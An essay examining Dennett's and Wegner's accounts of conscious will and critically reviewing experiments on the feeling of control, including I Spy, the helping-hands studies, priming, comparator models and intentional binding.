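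The desktop metaphor implies a user, and a user inside the brain would bring back the Cartesian Theatre. Dennett avoided this by explaining the illusion through our dealings with other people. In *The Self as a Responding—and Responsible—Artifact* (2003), he argued that competing processes in the brain produce an agent who is only partly coherent. He thought the illusion of a single self in charge evolved because people communicate and have to respond to requests and questions about what they decide and do. If a colleague asks the coffee drinker why she took his cup, a list of competing brain processes would be no use to him, even if she could give one, because he wants to hear from one person who had a reason. The simplified account helps him, and she can also use it when she thinks about what to do next.

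In his earlier essay on narrative gravity, Dennett suggested how people came to ask themselves such questions, adapting a story from the psychologist Julian Jaynes. Our ancestors got into the habit of asking for help aloud and of answering when others asked. One day, somebody asked a question when nobody else was around, heard it, and thought of an answer. Speaking aloud had passed a problem from one part of the brain to another that the first couldn't reach directly. People later learned to do this silently, and much of conscious thought grew out of the habit.

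Dennett admitted that this was speculation. His evidence that parts of the brain have trouble reaching one another came from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one experiment, patients felt an object in a bag with the left hand, which sends ordinary touch signals to the right hemisphere, and had to name it aloud, which normally takes the left. If the object was a pencil, the patient would sometimes press its point hard into the palm. Pain signals go to both hemispheres, so the left could then guess that the object was sharp. The right hemisphere guided the guesses, for example with a smile when they got close. Gazzaniga thought that intact brains probably use such roundabout methods too. The experiment supports the idea that the brain can inform itself through the body, but it can't show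 how talking to oneself began.

Wegner also saw a social use for conscious thoughts, as previews of action, but Dennett gives more weight to reasons. A person who expects to have to explain an action may decide against it, so the practice of giving reasons can affect what people do, even when those reasons are partly made up.

### Paying off Wegner's loans

In his 2004 commentary *Calling in the Cartesian loans*, Dennett picked out three remarks from Wegner's book that he considered insightful but in need of rewording. Wegner wrote that we can't keep track of all the influences on our behaviour because "we inhabit an extraordinarily complicated machine". He also called conscious will a useful guide to ourselves and the person's guide to moral responsibility. Dennett asked who inhabits the machine and who consults the guide. The answer can't be a ghost, and it isn't clear that it could be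 just one part of the brain using another.

Dennett compared this way of writing to taking out a loan. An author may write for a while as if somebody lived inside the brain, provided that he later explains the same facts without that inner person. Dennett had defended Wegner's use of such language the year before in *Making Ourselves at Home in Our Machines* (2003), his review of the book. He had also sketched a way to restate Wegner's points without the theatre. In the commentary, he wanted to know how Wegner himself would do it.

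This is consistent with the inference claim. Dennett thought that we all sometimes confabulate, giving sincere but invented accounts of our own lives, and he readily accepted that we lack a direct view of what causes our actions. He was less sympathetic to the inefficacy claim. Morris notes that he briefly disputed the evidence for it in *Freedom Evolves*. But his main argument was that free will survives even if unconscious processes start our actions, so he didn't need to show that the claim is false.

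Wegner and Dennett differed more sharply over the word "illusion". Wegner applied it to the self as well as to conscious will. Dennett also called the unified Cartesian self, the boss in the theatre, an illusion, but he thought that selves are real in the way that centres of gravity are.

Wegner and Dennett also disagreed about responsibility. Wegner tied it to the feeling of having done something, while Dennett thought it depends on whether a person can properly be asked to answer for what happened. On Dennett's view, the woman who cursed her relative can't properly be asked to answer for the broken hip, however guilty she feels.

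### Free will without a boss

In a 2003 interview with Bailey about *Freedom Evolves* for the magazine *Reason*, Dennett said that human freedom is real and that evolution helps us see what it is. According to *Daniel Dennett's Choice*, a review of the book, it describes people as "evolved animals without souls but with free will". Dennett later argued similarly against Sam Harris.

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett writes, "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything" (quoted in *Who are you*, a reader's 2003 blog post). He was criticising the philosopher Robert Kane's attempt to find a place in decision-making for events that earlier causes don't fix, but the line applies just as well to people who find Libet's results frightening. If the coffee drinker is only the flash of awareness just before she moves, the earlier brain activity happened to her, but if she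 is the whole system, it is something she did.

The blogger wondered why the self should then stop at the brain and leave out the rest of the body. This isn't a serious problem for Dennett, who could include the body too. But he needs more than a large self to explain responsibility, because a seizure also starts in a person's own brain and nobody holds her responsible for it.

Morris raises the difficulty with the case of a man who kills someone while sleepwalking, and he grants that Dennett has an answer. Dennett holds that a wrongdoer is culpable if he accepts his punishment, or ought to, because he can see that the benefits of living in a society depend on such rules. The sleepwalker had no control over the killing, so he has no reason to accept punishment for it.

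Morris's main complaint is that enlarging the self does not restore the kind of control people thought they had. He thinks most of us picture the self as a boss in the brain who makes decisions at the moment of action, and that we want to praise or punish this boss. If the experiments show that the boss does nothing, calling the processes that produce our decisions "the self" does not give the boss control.

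Dennett would agree that it won't, but he had a different kind of control in mind. *Short take on a book* (2021), a critical post on the blog Why Evolution Is True about his published debate with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, reports that Dennett understood free will as "responsible, reliable self-control". He credited it to people who have had a decent upbringing and who respond to reasons and to guidance from other responsible people. The coffee drinker can have this control even if her conscious decision did not start the movement. This answers the point about control as long as the processes that move her arm respond to reasons, and experiments on coloured spots and spontaneous hand movements can't show whether they do.

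Morris's argument about what people deserve is stronger. He thinks that philosophers who argue about free will are mostly arguing about whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer, regardless of any good that might come of it. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett justified holding people responsible on the grounds that it leads more of them to behave responsibly. Hard determinists, who think that determinism is true and rules out free will, can accept punishment on the same grounds. Morris concludes that Dennett's disagreement with them is merely verbal. Dennett had partly conceded this in *Freedom Evolves*, where he wrote that a hard determinist who shared his moral outlook would hold a view "only terminologically different" from his own. But he also maintained that his kind of free will gives people everything valuable they have wanted from free will, and he rejected the traditional demand for more.

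To show that accepting punishment is not the same as deserving it, Morris imagines a man in a caste society where any commoner who touches royal property must die. The man drinks from a plain cup he finds by a river. It turns out to be the king's, and he agrees that he should die, though he clearly doesn't deserve to. Dennett could reply that he was talking about people who understand a good justification for their punishment, and this punishment has none. That answers the example, but not the broader objection. Dennett doesn't defend the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for its own sake.

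The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker criticised a different part of Dennett's view, the idea that the self is a fiction. This idea also raises a problem about responsibility. No court can try a fictional character such as Raskolnikov, the murderer in *Crime and Punishment*. If the coffee drinker is also only a character, in a story that her brain produces, it is hard to see how she could owe anyone an apology.

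In *Artifactual selves*, Dennett (2016) replied that Baker had missed the possibility of a theorist's fiction, such as the Equator, which is an abstraction and not an illusion. He grouped selves with dollars, poems and software, which are not made of any material but depend on material things.

Dollars are a helpful comparison because people really do owe them, but the debtor is a human being who can earn the money. To answer the objection fully, Dennett should say that the human being took the coffee and can be blamed for it, while her self is the character that she and others refer to when they work out what she is responsible for. His theory allows this, although calling the self the "chief fictional character" of a person's autobiography rather obscures it.

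Stories leave many questions about their characters open, and Dennett thought the same is true of selves. So there may be no fact about whether the coffee drinker meant to annoy her colleague, even though the colleague and any court judging her would assume there was.

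## Experiments that create a false feeling of control

If people infer from cues that they willed an action, as Wegner believed, experimenters should be able to produce the feeling of having willed it by supplying those cues, even when someone else performs the action. Wegner and his colleagues tried this first with a shared computer mouse and later with another person's arms. In other experiments, they weakened the feeling in people who were answering questions themselves.

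### I Spy

Wegner and Wheatley modelled the I Spy experiment on the Ouija board, whose pointer seems to move by itself while several people rest their fingers on it. Each of 51 undergraduates sat across a table from a confederate posing as another student. Both put their fingertips on a board fixed to the top of a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty small toys. Every thirty seconds or so, the student heard a few seconds of music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then marked a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark into a score from 0 to 100.

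The student also heard words over the headphones, such as "swan", which the experimenter passed off as a mild distraction. The confederate heard only instructions, which on four trials were to steer the cursor to a particular toy and stop there at the end of a countdown. The student heard the name of that toy 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after. On the other trials the confederate let the student choose where to stop.

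If Wegner was right about priority, the students should have felt most strongly that they intended a forced stop when they heard the toy's name 5 seconds or 1 second beforehand. Their ratings were higher for those two timings than for the other two. On average, they rated the forced stops 52% intended and the free stops 56%. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people can feel they willed an event that their own thoughts cannot have caused.

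The statistical evidence for this is weak. The rise and fall was the only significant trend across the four timings (F(1,47) = 5.00), and a trend at least that strong would turn up about three times in a hundred if timing made no difference. The confederates failed to force many of the stops because the cursor was too far from the toy or was already passing it. Wegner and Wheatley excluded those trials, along with any on which the cursor ended up closer to a different toy. This left between 27 and 40 usable answers at each timing, and only eight students had a usable answer at all four.

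They assumed that the answers were missing at random, which is doubtful. A confederate would have found it easier to reach the swan when the student wasn't pushing the other way, so the remaining trials may include too many in which the student was helping.

Wegner and Wheatley did look for signs that students were helping to move the board to the named toys. On the free trials, students stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy whose name they had just heard, and 7.83 centimetres from it when they had heard the name of something not in the picture. The difference was not significant, so hearing a word did not by itself lead them to the toy. But many students said afterwards that they had searched the picture for the things named. A student who has just spotted the swan and feels the board drifting towards it might well go along or add a push. This couldn't show up on the free trials,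 because the confederate wasn't steering towards anything.

### Sharing a mouse

The ratings for the free stops are strangely low. If 100 means that a person intended to stop, people who chose where to stop should have scored well above 56. *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (Reimer, 2020) attributes this point to the philosopher Sven Walter, who concluded that the free stops didn't feel fully intended either.

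According to Reimer, the students were judging how much their hands had contributed rather than whether their thoughts had caused anything. This explanation builds on an earlier dispute over a story in Wegner's book. Wegner was once working the joystick of a video game in a toy shop, believing that he was making a monkey hop over barrels, when the machine was only running a demonstration. He took this as a case of someone thinking they are doing something when they are not. Walter and Timothy O'Connor replied that he was doing something, namely moving the joystick, and was wrong only about its effects.

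In I Spy the equipment worked properly, so Reimer attributes the uncertainty to the partner. Two people moving one board constantly respond to each other's pushes. A student who felt the board slow near the swan couldn't tell whether her partner was stopping it or following her lead. Without knowing her partner's share of the movement, she couldn't judge her own, so a mark near the middle of the line was a sensible answer.

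Reimer is probably right about how the students understood the question. If so, I Spy doesn't show that they felt a thought cause an action. But this doesn't explain the effect of timing, because a student's hand should have contributed as much when she heard the word 30 seconds before the stop as when she heard it 1 second before. Perhaps a recent word led her to push a little harder towards the toy. Otherwise she must have been using her recent thoughts as a clue to what her hand had done, which is close to the inference claim.

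However the students interpreted the question, the experiment has no bearing on the inefficacy claim. Another person made the forced stops, so the students' thoughts did not cause them. This is not evidence about whether a student's thoughts cause the stops she makes alone.

### Helping hands

In I Spy, a student could reasonably wonder whether she had caused the stop. In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman removed most of that doubt with an old pantomime trick. Each participant stood in front of a full-length mirror, wearing a smock that hid her arms. Another student, the helper, stood out of sight behind her and reached forward through sleeves at the shoulders of the smock, so that in the mirror the helper's arms appeared in place of her own. Over headphones, the helper heard 26 instructions, such as to wave hello with the right hand or to give the OK sign with both.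 Sixteen of the 33 participants heard the instructions too, and the rest heard nothing.

Afterwards the participants rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how much they had felt that they were consciously willing them to move, both on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Wegner and colleagues averaged the two ratings. Participants who had heard the instructions averaged 3.00, and those who had not averaged 2.05.

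Both averages are in the lower half of the scale, and hearing the instructions didn't reliably change whether the arms looked or felt like the participant's own. Wegner and colleagues accepted that the participants knew they couldn't control someone else's arms, and suggested that they answered "as if" they could. So the experiment produced at most a faint impression of control and not a mistaken belief.

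It might not have produced even that. A participant who hears "wave hello", sees a hand wave and then has to rate her control over it may give the answer she thinks the experimenters want. No participant could state the hypothesis when asked, but a leading question can influence people who don't know what the study is about. Wegner and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a measure that is harder to fake.

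This time 137 students took part, and the helper wore a rubber band on one wrist and snapped it once before the arm movements and once after them. Electrodes on the participant's fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when people are startled or aroused. A new group heard instructions that didn't match the movements. Participants rated their control at 2.46 on average with matching instructions, 1.74 with none and 1.77 with the wrong ones. The first snap affected all three groups about equally. At the second snap, participants who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly as before, while the other two groups reacted much less.

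Wegner and colleagues suggested that the first of these groups had come to empathise with the arms. But in their data, the strength of a participant's reaction to the second snap was almost unrelated to her rating of control (a correlation of 0.05) and modestly related to how well she thought she could anticipate the movements (0.25). People who know what a pair of hands is about to do may simply be watching them more attentively. The matching instructions clearly affected the participants, but a raised skin response needn't mean that they felt in control.

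A third experiment, with 123 students, varied the timing of the instructions. Wegner and colleagues also suspected that some participants had been making the movements themselves under the smock, so they asked one group to do this on purpose and another to tap their legs instead.

| What participants heard and did | Average rating of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| No instructions | 1.82 |
| Instructions 3 seconds after the helper | 1.71 |
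| Instructions at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| Instructions 3 seconds before the helper | 2.55 |
| Instructions at the same time, while making small matching movements | 2.87 |
| Instructions at the same time, while tapping their legs | 2.32 |

Taken together, the four groups who heard the instructions in time gave higher ratings than the other two (2.47 against 1.76), as the principle of priority predicts. But the group who only heard the instructions along with the helper, as in the first two experiments, rated their control just 0.2 points above the group who heard nothing, so the overall result depends mainly on the other three groups who heard the instructions in time. The high rating from those who copied the movements suggests that sensations from a person's own muscles can add to the feeling of control, which fits Wegner's later view that people estimate authorship from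 many cues at once.

Research on the better-known rubber hand illusion shows how hard it is to rule out expectation. An experimenter strokes a visible fake hand while stroking the person's real hand out of sight. When the strokes are in time with each other, many people report that the fake hand feels like their own. Out-of-time strokes weaken the effect, so researchers use them for comparison. Reader (2022), in *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?*, showed people videos of the procedure and asked what they would expect to feel, first in their own words and then on a questionnaire. The 58 people in the final analysis had never heard of the illusion, but they still expected a stronger effect from the in-time strokes. Their own descriptions suggested that some of the expectations they reported on the questionnaire came from the questionnaire itself.

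The same test would work for the helping-hands experiment. If people who had only watched a video of the experiment predicted higher ratings when the instructions matched the movements, the difference between 3.00 and 2.05 would be hard to interpret.

Later researchers have replicated the basic effect. Cioffi, Hackett and Moore, in *Synchronous stimulation in the rubber hand illusion task*, had 30 people watch an experimenter's gloved arm in a mirror. Participants rated their control between 3.5 and 3.8 on average when the gestures matched the instructions, and between 1.1 and 1.2 when they didn't. This difference is much larger than Wegner's, but every participant experienced both conditions, which gave them a better chance to work out what the researchers were comparing.

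Each session began with the rubber hand illusion. Matching instructions did more to make the experimenter's arm feel like the participant's own after in-time stroking than after out-of-time stroking, but their effect on felt control was not significantly larger. Participants who only wanted to please the experimenters would have had little reason to raise one rating and not the other, though they had just answered several questions about whether a rubber hand felt like theirs, which may have given them such a reason.

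Cioffi and colleagues changed too much of Wegner's I Spy experiment for their study to count as a direct replication. No direct replication seems to have been published.

### Clever hands

People can also falsely feel that they have caused harm. Wegner and colleagues describe a study of voodoo curses in which Emily Pronin and Wegner led some participants to think malevolent thoughts about a person. These participants were more likely than others to claim responsibility for harming that person, like the woman who cursed her relative under her breath.

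Facilitated communication led people to make the opposite mistake and attribute their own actions to someone else. In this technique, a facilitator holds or steadies the hand of a client with a communication disorder at a keyboard, supposedly so that the client can type. Facilitators were often convinced that they had helped the client communicate. According to Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, successive reviews found no empirical support for the claim that the messages came from the client, and several studies suggested that the facilitator had written them.

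Wegner and Valerie Fuller produced a similar mistake in the laboratory, in work that Wegner and Wheatley summarise. A student placed her fingers on a "yes" key and a "no" key, and a confederate's fingers rested on top of hers. The experimenters asked her to sense the confederate's unconscious muscle movements and press the keys for the confederate. She then heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital of the United States, and believed that the confederate could hear them too. But the confederate heard nothing and made no relevant movements. The students got 87% of the answers right, yet they credited the confederate with 37% of the influence on those answers.

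*Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003), the published report, adds experiments in which participants tried to answer at random and couldn't. They were right more often on easy questions than on hard ones, and neither extra opportunity nor an incentive eliminated this pattern. So a person's knowledge can guide her fingers even when she is trying not to use it.

Wegner explained the students' mistake by exclusivity, because the confederate seemed to be another possible cause. That seems right, but the students reasoned fairly from false information, as the inference claim would lead us to expect. The experimenters had told them that a second person was hearing the questions and moving slightly in response. If that had been true, it would have been reasonable to give that person some credit.

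This result doesn't support the inefficacy claim either. A student who heard the question about Washington presumably knew the answer, probably consciously. Her knowledge may well have determined which key she pressed, even though she misjudged how much she contributed to the answer.

### Hidden words and arrows

Psychologists can also put an idea into someone's head by priming, which means presenting a word or picture that brings it to mind, sometimes too briefly for the person to notice. Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) had people try to stop a square moving across a screen, knowing that the computer might stop it instead. People felt more responsible for the stop when the experimenters had primed the position where the square ended up. Merely having the result in mind seems to have been enough, since further experiments indicated that the prime did not work by giving people a goal or intention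 to stop the square there.

*Unconscious modulation of the conscious experience of voluntary control* (Linser and Goschke, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that the primes can be entirely unconscious. In one experiment, 67 students in Dresden pressed either of two keys whenever they heard a tone, and a blue or yellow circle then appeared. The keys had no effect on the colour. Before each press, the screen showed the word "blue", the word "yellow" or a scrambled word for a twentieth of a second, followed by a row of letters that masked it. After every 40 trials, the students estimated how much control they had over the colours, from 0% to 100%. They gave higher estimates when the hidden word had matched the colour that followed.

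Linser and Goschke found the same thing with arrows instead of colours. Students who tried to identify the hidden arrows were right 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing, but matching arrows still raised their estimates of control.

Linser and Goschke thought that the brain compares the result it expects with the actual result, and treats a match as a sign that the person caused it. They agreed with Wegner that the feeling of control is fallible, but not that it is always wrong. Visual illusions don't show that we never see things as they are, and a mechanism that constantly misled animals about the effects of their actions would be unlikely to evolve. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from experiments like these that the feeling is generally wrong. All of these experimenters set out to create misleading situations, so their results don't show how often the feeling misleads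 people in ordinary life.

The evidence that the primes worked unconsciously has a weakness. In the colour experiment, Linser and Goschke tested afterwards whether students could identify the hidden words, and counted the lower-scoring half as unaware. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, warns against this kind of selection after the fact. Short awareness tests are inexact, so some people score low through bad luck and are more aware than their scores suggest. An effect that depends on seeing the words can therefore look unconscious. The arrow experiment is less open to this objection, because Linser and Goschke excluded only two people, who had said they could identify the arrows.

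In 2023, researchers tried to reproduce both results without sorting people afterwards. For the hidden words, they used 50 practice trials to adjust the display for each participant beforehand. The words affected estimates of control only when people could see them. Picture primes, whether hidden or visible, did not significantly change the estimates, although the visible ones changed how quickly people responded. Almost 40% of all the ratings in these experiments were zero, whatever the primes were, so the setup often gave participants no illusion of control.

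A prime can also suggest which action to take, rather than what result to expect. *From action intentions to action effects* describes work by Dorit Wenke and colleagues, whose participants pressed a left or right key in response to an arrow. Before it, a hidden arrow pointed the same way or the opposite way. Sidarus et al. (2017) report that people felt less control over what followed when the hidden arrow clashed with their action, though the hidden arrows did not change how predictable the results were. They suggest that the clash made choosing harder, and that people had a vague sense of something going wrong. If so, the feeling of control depends partly on ease of choosing, a factor not among Wegner's three principles.

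Visible primes have given conflicting results. Sidarus and colleagues describe experiments in which these primes also lowered the sense of control when they clashed with the action. But in *You should read this!* (2013), people who saw the word "left" or "right" before pressing a key felt less control over the tone that followed if they had done what the word said. A visible word may seem like an order, which on Wegner's account would weaken the feeling of control.

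Hidden primes don't always change the feeling of control either. In *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming*, ratings of control did not differ significantly whether a hidden arrow matched the response or clashed with it. This held for both the comparison group and people with functional movement disorders, who have trouble controlling their movements without the nerve damage that would ordinarily explain it.

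## Whether the feeling of control comes from prediction or hindsight

Linser and Goschke explained the effect of their hidden words by proposing that the brain compares the result it expects with the result it gets. The idea comes from research on how people control movement. In 2000 the neuroscientists Chris Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert used it to explain the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. Their comparator model is the main rival to Wegner's theory because it traces the feeling of control to the system that moves the body.

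### One movement, step by step

Seghezzi, Zirone and colleagues (2019) set out the steps of the model in *The Brain in (Willed) Action*. It starts with a goal, which for the coffee drinker is to have her hand around the cup. A process in her brain called an inverse model computes the commands that will move her arm there from its present position. The commands go to her muscles, and a copy of them, the efference copy, goes to another process called a forward model, which uses it to predict what she will see and feel as her arm moves. Her brain then compares the prediction with the signals that arrive from her eyes, skin and joints. If they match, the movement feels like hers.

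Now suppose a colleague bumps her elbow. Her hand swings left, although her commands would have taken it straight ahead. The signals no longer match the prediction, so her brain changes the commands to bring the hand back, and the swing does not feel like something she did. If she had relaxed her arm and the colleague had lifted it, she would have sent no command, so her brain would have had no prediction to compare with the signals.

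The comparison may also explain why people can't tickle themselves. A touch that the brain has predicted is uninformative, so it feels weaker than the same touch from someone else. Frith (2013) notes in *The psychology of volition* that even a small distortion of the touch brings the tickle back. But Nezu, Fujino and colleagues (2026) warn in *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* that other factors, such as expectation and later interpretation, may also weaken the sensation.

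The prediction doesn't have to match the feedback exactly for a movement to feel normal. Frith describes an experiment in which people steered a cursor straight ahead on a screen while misleading feedback forced them to move their hand slightly to one side. They didn't notice the correction as long as the deviation was less than about 15 degrees. So the brain can detect and correct a mismatch while the movement still feels normal. The comparator model therefore also needs an account of how large a mismatch has to be before the feeling changes.

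Each theory has trouble explaining the best evidence for the other. The comparator model can't easily explain why hearing the instructions raised participants' ratings of control in the helping-hands experiment, since the participants sent no commands to the helper's arms. Wegner's three principles don't explain why a touch feels weaker when a person produces it herself.

Seghezzi and colleagues tried to decide between the theories by pooling brain-scanning studies, 17 on intending a movement and 14 on agency, the sense that a movement is one's own. Neither theory came with predictions about the brain, so they reasoned that if a single inference after the event produced the feelings of both intention and agency, the same brain areas should be active for both, whereas the comparator model implies partly separate areas within the movement system. They found some shared areas and some separate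 ones, which fits the comparator model better. But many of the agency studies altered what people saw of their own movements, and this may explain why visual areas were more active in those studies, regardless of whether participants felt agency.

### Binding an action to its effect

Expectations can easily affect ratings of control, so many researchers prefer an indirect measure that Patrick Haggard and colleagues introduced in 2002. Their participants pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 250 milliseconds later. They judged the press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier. Haggard's group called this intentional binding, because the two events seem closer together in time than they are.

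The participants watched a hand move around a clock face, as in Libet's experiments, and reported where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) explains that the hand takes 2,560 milliseconds to go round and that each kind of judgement has its own block of trials. In some blocks, people press without hearing a tone or hear a tone without pressing. The researchers use these blocks to measure people's baseline error, which they then subtract. If someone judges her press 10 milliseconds later when a tone follows than when none does, and judges the tone 40 milliseconds earlier when she has triggered it than when it comes by itself, her binding is 50 milliseconds.

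Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues (2012) report in *It's Not My Fault* that early studies found 20 to 61 milliseconds of binding, and that later ones with altered designs often found more than 100. These effects are small, and in their own experiment a person's judgements of the same kind of event typically varied by 75 to 100 milliseconds between trials, so binding only shows up in averages over many trials.

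Haggard's group also used a magnetic pulse to make participants' fingers twitch and press the key. Participants judged the twitch and the tone to be further apart than they were. This reversal is the main reason for thinking that binding depends on intention. Researchers have since used binding to study the sense of agency in many groups, including people with schizophrenia.

A chosen key press differs from a twitch in several ways, though, because the person intends it, decides when the tone will come and can predict which tone it will be. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) separates some of these factors and concludes that binding does not depend on predicting a particular result. If so, binding is weak evidence for the comparator model, even if it depends on acting.

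### Losing money after the fact

Takahata and colleagues used binding to test whether events after an action can change how people experience it. They first taught 22 people that one tone meant winning 500 yen, another meant losing 500 yen and a third meant neither. The participants then pressed a key to play an on-screen slot machine, and one of the tones followed 250 milliseconds later. The tones came in random order, so participants couldn't know which one would follow when they pressed the key.

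Binding was weaker when the tone meant a loss than when it meant a win or nothing. The judged time of the press also shifted less towards the tone after a loss than after a win. An event a quarter of a second after the press had therefore affected when people thought they had pressed. This is postdiction, in which later events shape the experience of an earlier moment, as the green spot did in the colour phi illusion.

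Takahata and colleagues linked the result to people's habit of taking less credit for bad outcomes. They also checked that people's timing was no more erratic after a loss. But the clock hand stayed on the screen for at least a second and a half after the tone, and participants answered only after that, so the loss might have changed their memory of the press rather than the experience itself. Dennett and Kinsbourne would say that no further fact could settle whether the memory or the experience changed.

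Expectations also affect the judgements. Frith describes experiments in which people judged their press as later when the result followed it 75% of the time than when it followed 50% of the time. They could have learned these odds only from earlier trials, so their brains had the information before they pressed. When the result followed only half the time, the judged time of the press also depended on what happened afterwards. People seem to have relied on hindsight when they couldn't predict the result well.

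### Weighing the cues

Findings like these have led many researchers to think that both prediction and hindsight contribute to the feeling of control. Nezu and colleagues describe an approach called cue integration, which holds that the brain combines predictions from motor commands, signals from the senses, and beliefs about the situation, and gives more weight to the more reliable sources.

In the standard mathematics, a cue's reliability is one divided by its variance, which is the square of the typical spread of its estimates. Its weight is its reliability divided by the total reliability of all cues. If a prediction about the time of an event has a spread of 10 milliseconds and the sensory signal has a spread of 20, their reliabilities are 1/100 and 1/400, so the prediction gets 80% of the weight and the signal gets 20%. In a noisy room, the signal's spread would grow, and the brain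 should rely on the prediction even more.

Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013), in *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, applied this idea to binding. They considered the proposal that people judge the time of a press by taking a weighted average of information about the press and the tone. If the tone gets a tenth of the weight, a press 250 milliseconds before it will seem to have happened 25 milliseconds later than it did. A faint or blurred tone should get less weight and so shift the judged time less.

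Cue integration adds a rule for what happens when cues conflict, which Wegner's widened theory of 2004 lacked. Researchers can test this rule only if they measure or control how reliable each cue is. If they instead infer each cue's weight from people's answers, the rule can fit almost any answer.

Some researchers add that people form a sense of agency in two steps. First, cues such as prediction and touch produce a feeling of agency, without any thought about who is responsible. The person then makes a judgement of agency based on what she knows and believes. Nezu and colleagues think the comparator model better explains the feeling and Wegner's theory better explains the judgement. This is plausible, since Wegner usually asked people for judgements about unusual situations. But this division depends on having a good measure of the feeling, and researchers usually use binding for that.

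### Cause and effect without intention

The psychologist Marc Buehner has argued that binding depends more on causation than on intention. On this view, people judge two events as closer together in time when they believe that one caused the other, even if nobody acted. Mechanical causes can also produce binding, although Buehner found the strongest binding when people acted voluntarily and the effect followed quickly.

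In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues tested this in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button themselves, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself, and then estimated the delay before a tone. Their estimates were shorter for their own presses than for the button that moved by itself, the effect known as intentional binding. But the estimates were just as short when the virtual hand pressed the button. In a follow-up experiment, people reported more agency over their own presses than over the virtual hand's, so the binding did not reflect how much control they felt.

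Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to reproduce this in three experiments with 26 people each. The true delays were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, which average 467. The participants gave these average estimates, in milliseconds:

| Experiment | Own press | Virtual hand's press | Button moving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: each delay in its own run of trials | 271 | 335 | 308 |
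| 2: delays in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| 3: as 2, with replays of the participant's own hand movements | 378 | 410 | 411 |

People gave the shortest estimates for their own presses in all three experiments. Their estimates for the virtual hand were longer than for the button alone in the first experiment and about the same in the other two. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that Suzuki's participants drifted towards middling estimates, which hid a real difference, but their own data did not support this. They now suspect the problem was the hand-tracking cameras that Suzuki's group used, which can be slow and irregular. Nobody has tested that explanation.

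Wiesing and Zimmermann concluded that binding depends on intention, not causality. Their results count against Suzuki's finding, and since the button set off the tone in all three conditions, a causal link can't be the whole explanation. But people who pressed the button moved their hands and those who watched did not, so the difference might come from the movement, or the sensations it produced, rather than the intention.

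One way to separate prediction from hindsight is to move a person's finger for them. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 70 people switched on a virtual lightbulb, either by pressing a button themselves or by letting an experimenter push their finger down on it. The light came on 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds later. Participants estimated the delay and rated from 1 to 5 how much they had caused the light to come on.

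For half of the participants, the hands of their virtual body stayed still. These participants gave much higher ratings when they had pressed the button themselves but showed no binding, and at the two longer delays they gave shorter estimates for the presses they had not made. The other half had a virtual body that moved with them. Their ratings followed the same pattern, but they showed binding only at the 200-millisecond delay and the opposite effect at 600 milliseconds.

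Mariano and colleagues interpret this as an explicit sense of agency without an implicit one. But these people pressed a button, saw a light come on and said they had caused it, so binding seems more likely to be an unreliable sign of what they felt. The comparison between the two groups is also uncertain, because the second group practised in front of a virtual mirror and gave their answers in a different way.

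Binding can also occur when a key presses itself. In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Navare and colleagues had one group trigger tones by pressing a key and another listen to tones that followed an automatic keypress. They found binding in both groups and suggest that people can have a vicarious sense of agency over a machine's actions, as Wegner's participants did over the helper's arms. Scalp recordings suggested that the two kinds of binding may depend partly on different brain processes, with predictions from the motor system mattering more for people's own presses. But a simpler explanation for the second group's binding is that they expected the tone after the keypress, not that they felt in control of a key that moved by itself.

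Beliefs about causes can also affect binding. Takahata and colleagues describe an experiment, co-authored by Wegner, in which a magnetic device pulled the participant's finger onto a key. People showed some binding for these involuntary presses, but much less when the instructions did not imply that they had caused the effect. They showed the most binding when they pressed voluntarily. So acting, expecting the effect and believing oneself to be the cause can all contribute to binding. A change in binding therefore does not show which of them has changed, and researchers still have to ask people what they feel.

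### A paralysed man's sense of control

In ordinary movement, the command, the sight of the hand and the feel of it occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to the feeling of control. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, separated them in a man who could not move his hands because of a spinal injury. An implant of 96 electrodes recorded activity in the hand area of his motor cortex. A computer used this activity to work out which of four movements he was attempting, such as opening or closing his hand, and electrodes on his forearm then made his muscles carry it out.

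The researchers could make his hand do the opposite of what he was attempting. They covered his hand with a screen showing a virtual one, so that what he saw could differ from what he felt. After each movement they asked whether he had generated it. He always said yes when both the seen and felt movements matched his command, and 7.6% of the time when neither did. He said yes 68.9% of the time when only the felt movement matched, and 52.2% of the time when only the seen movement matched.

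The comparator model predicts these answers, but so does Wegner's principle of consistency. The researchers had told the man which movement to attempt, so he was thinking of opening his hand when he felt it close. The experiment can't show whether his brain was comparing the result with his command or with his thought.

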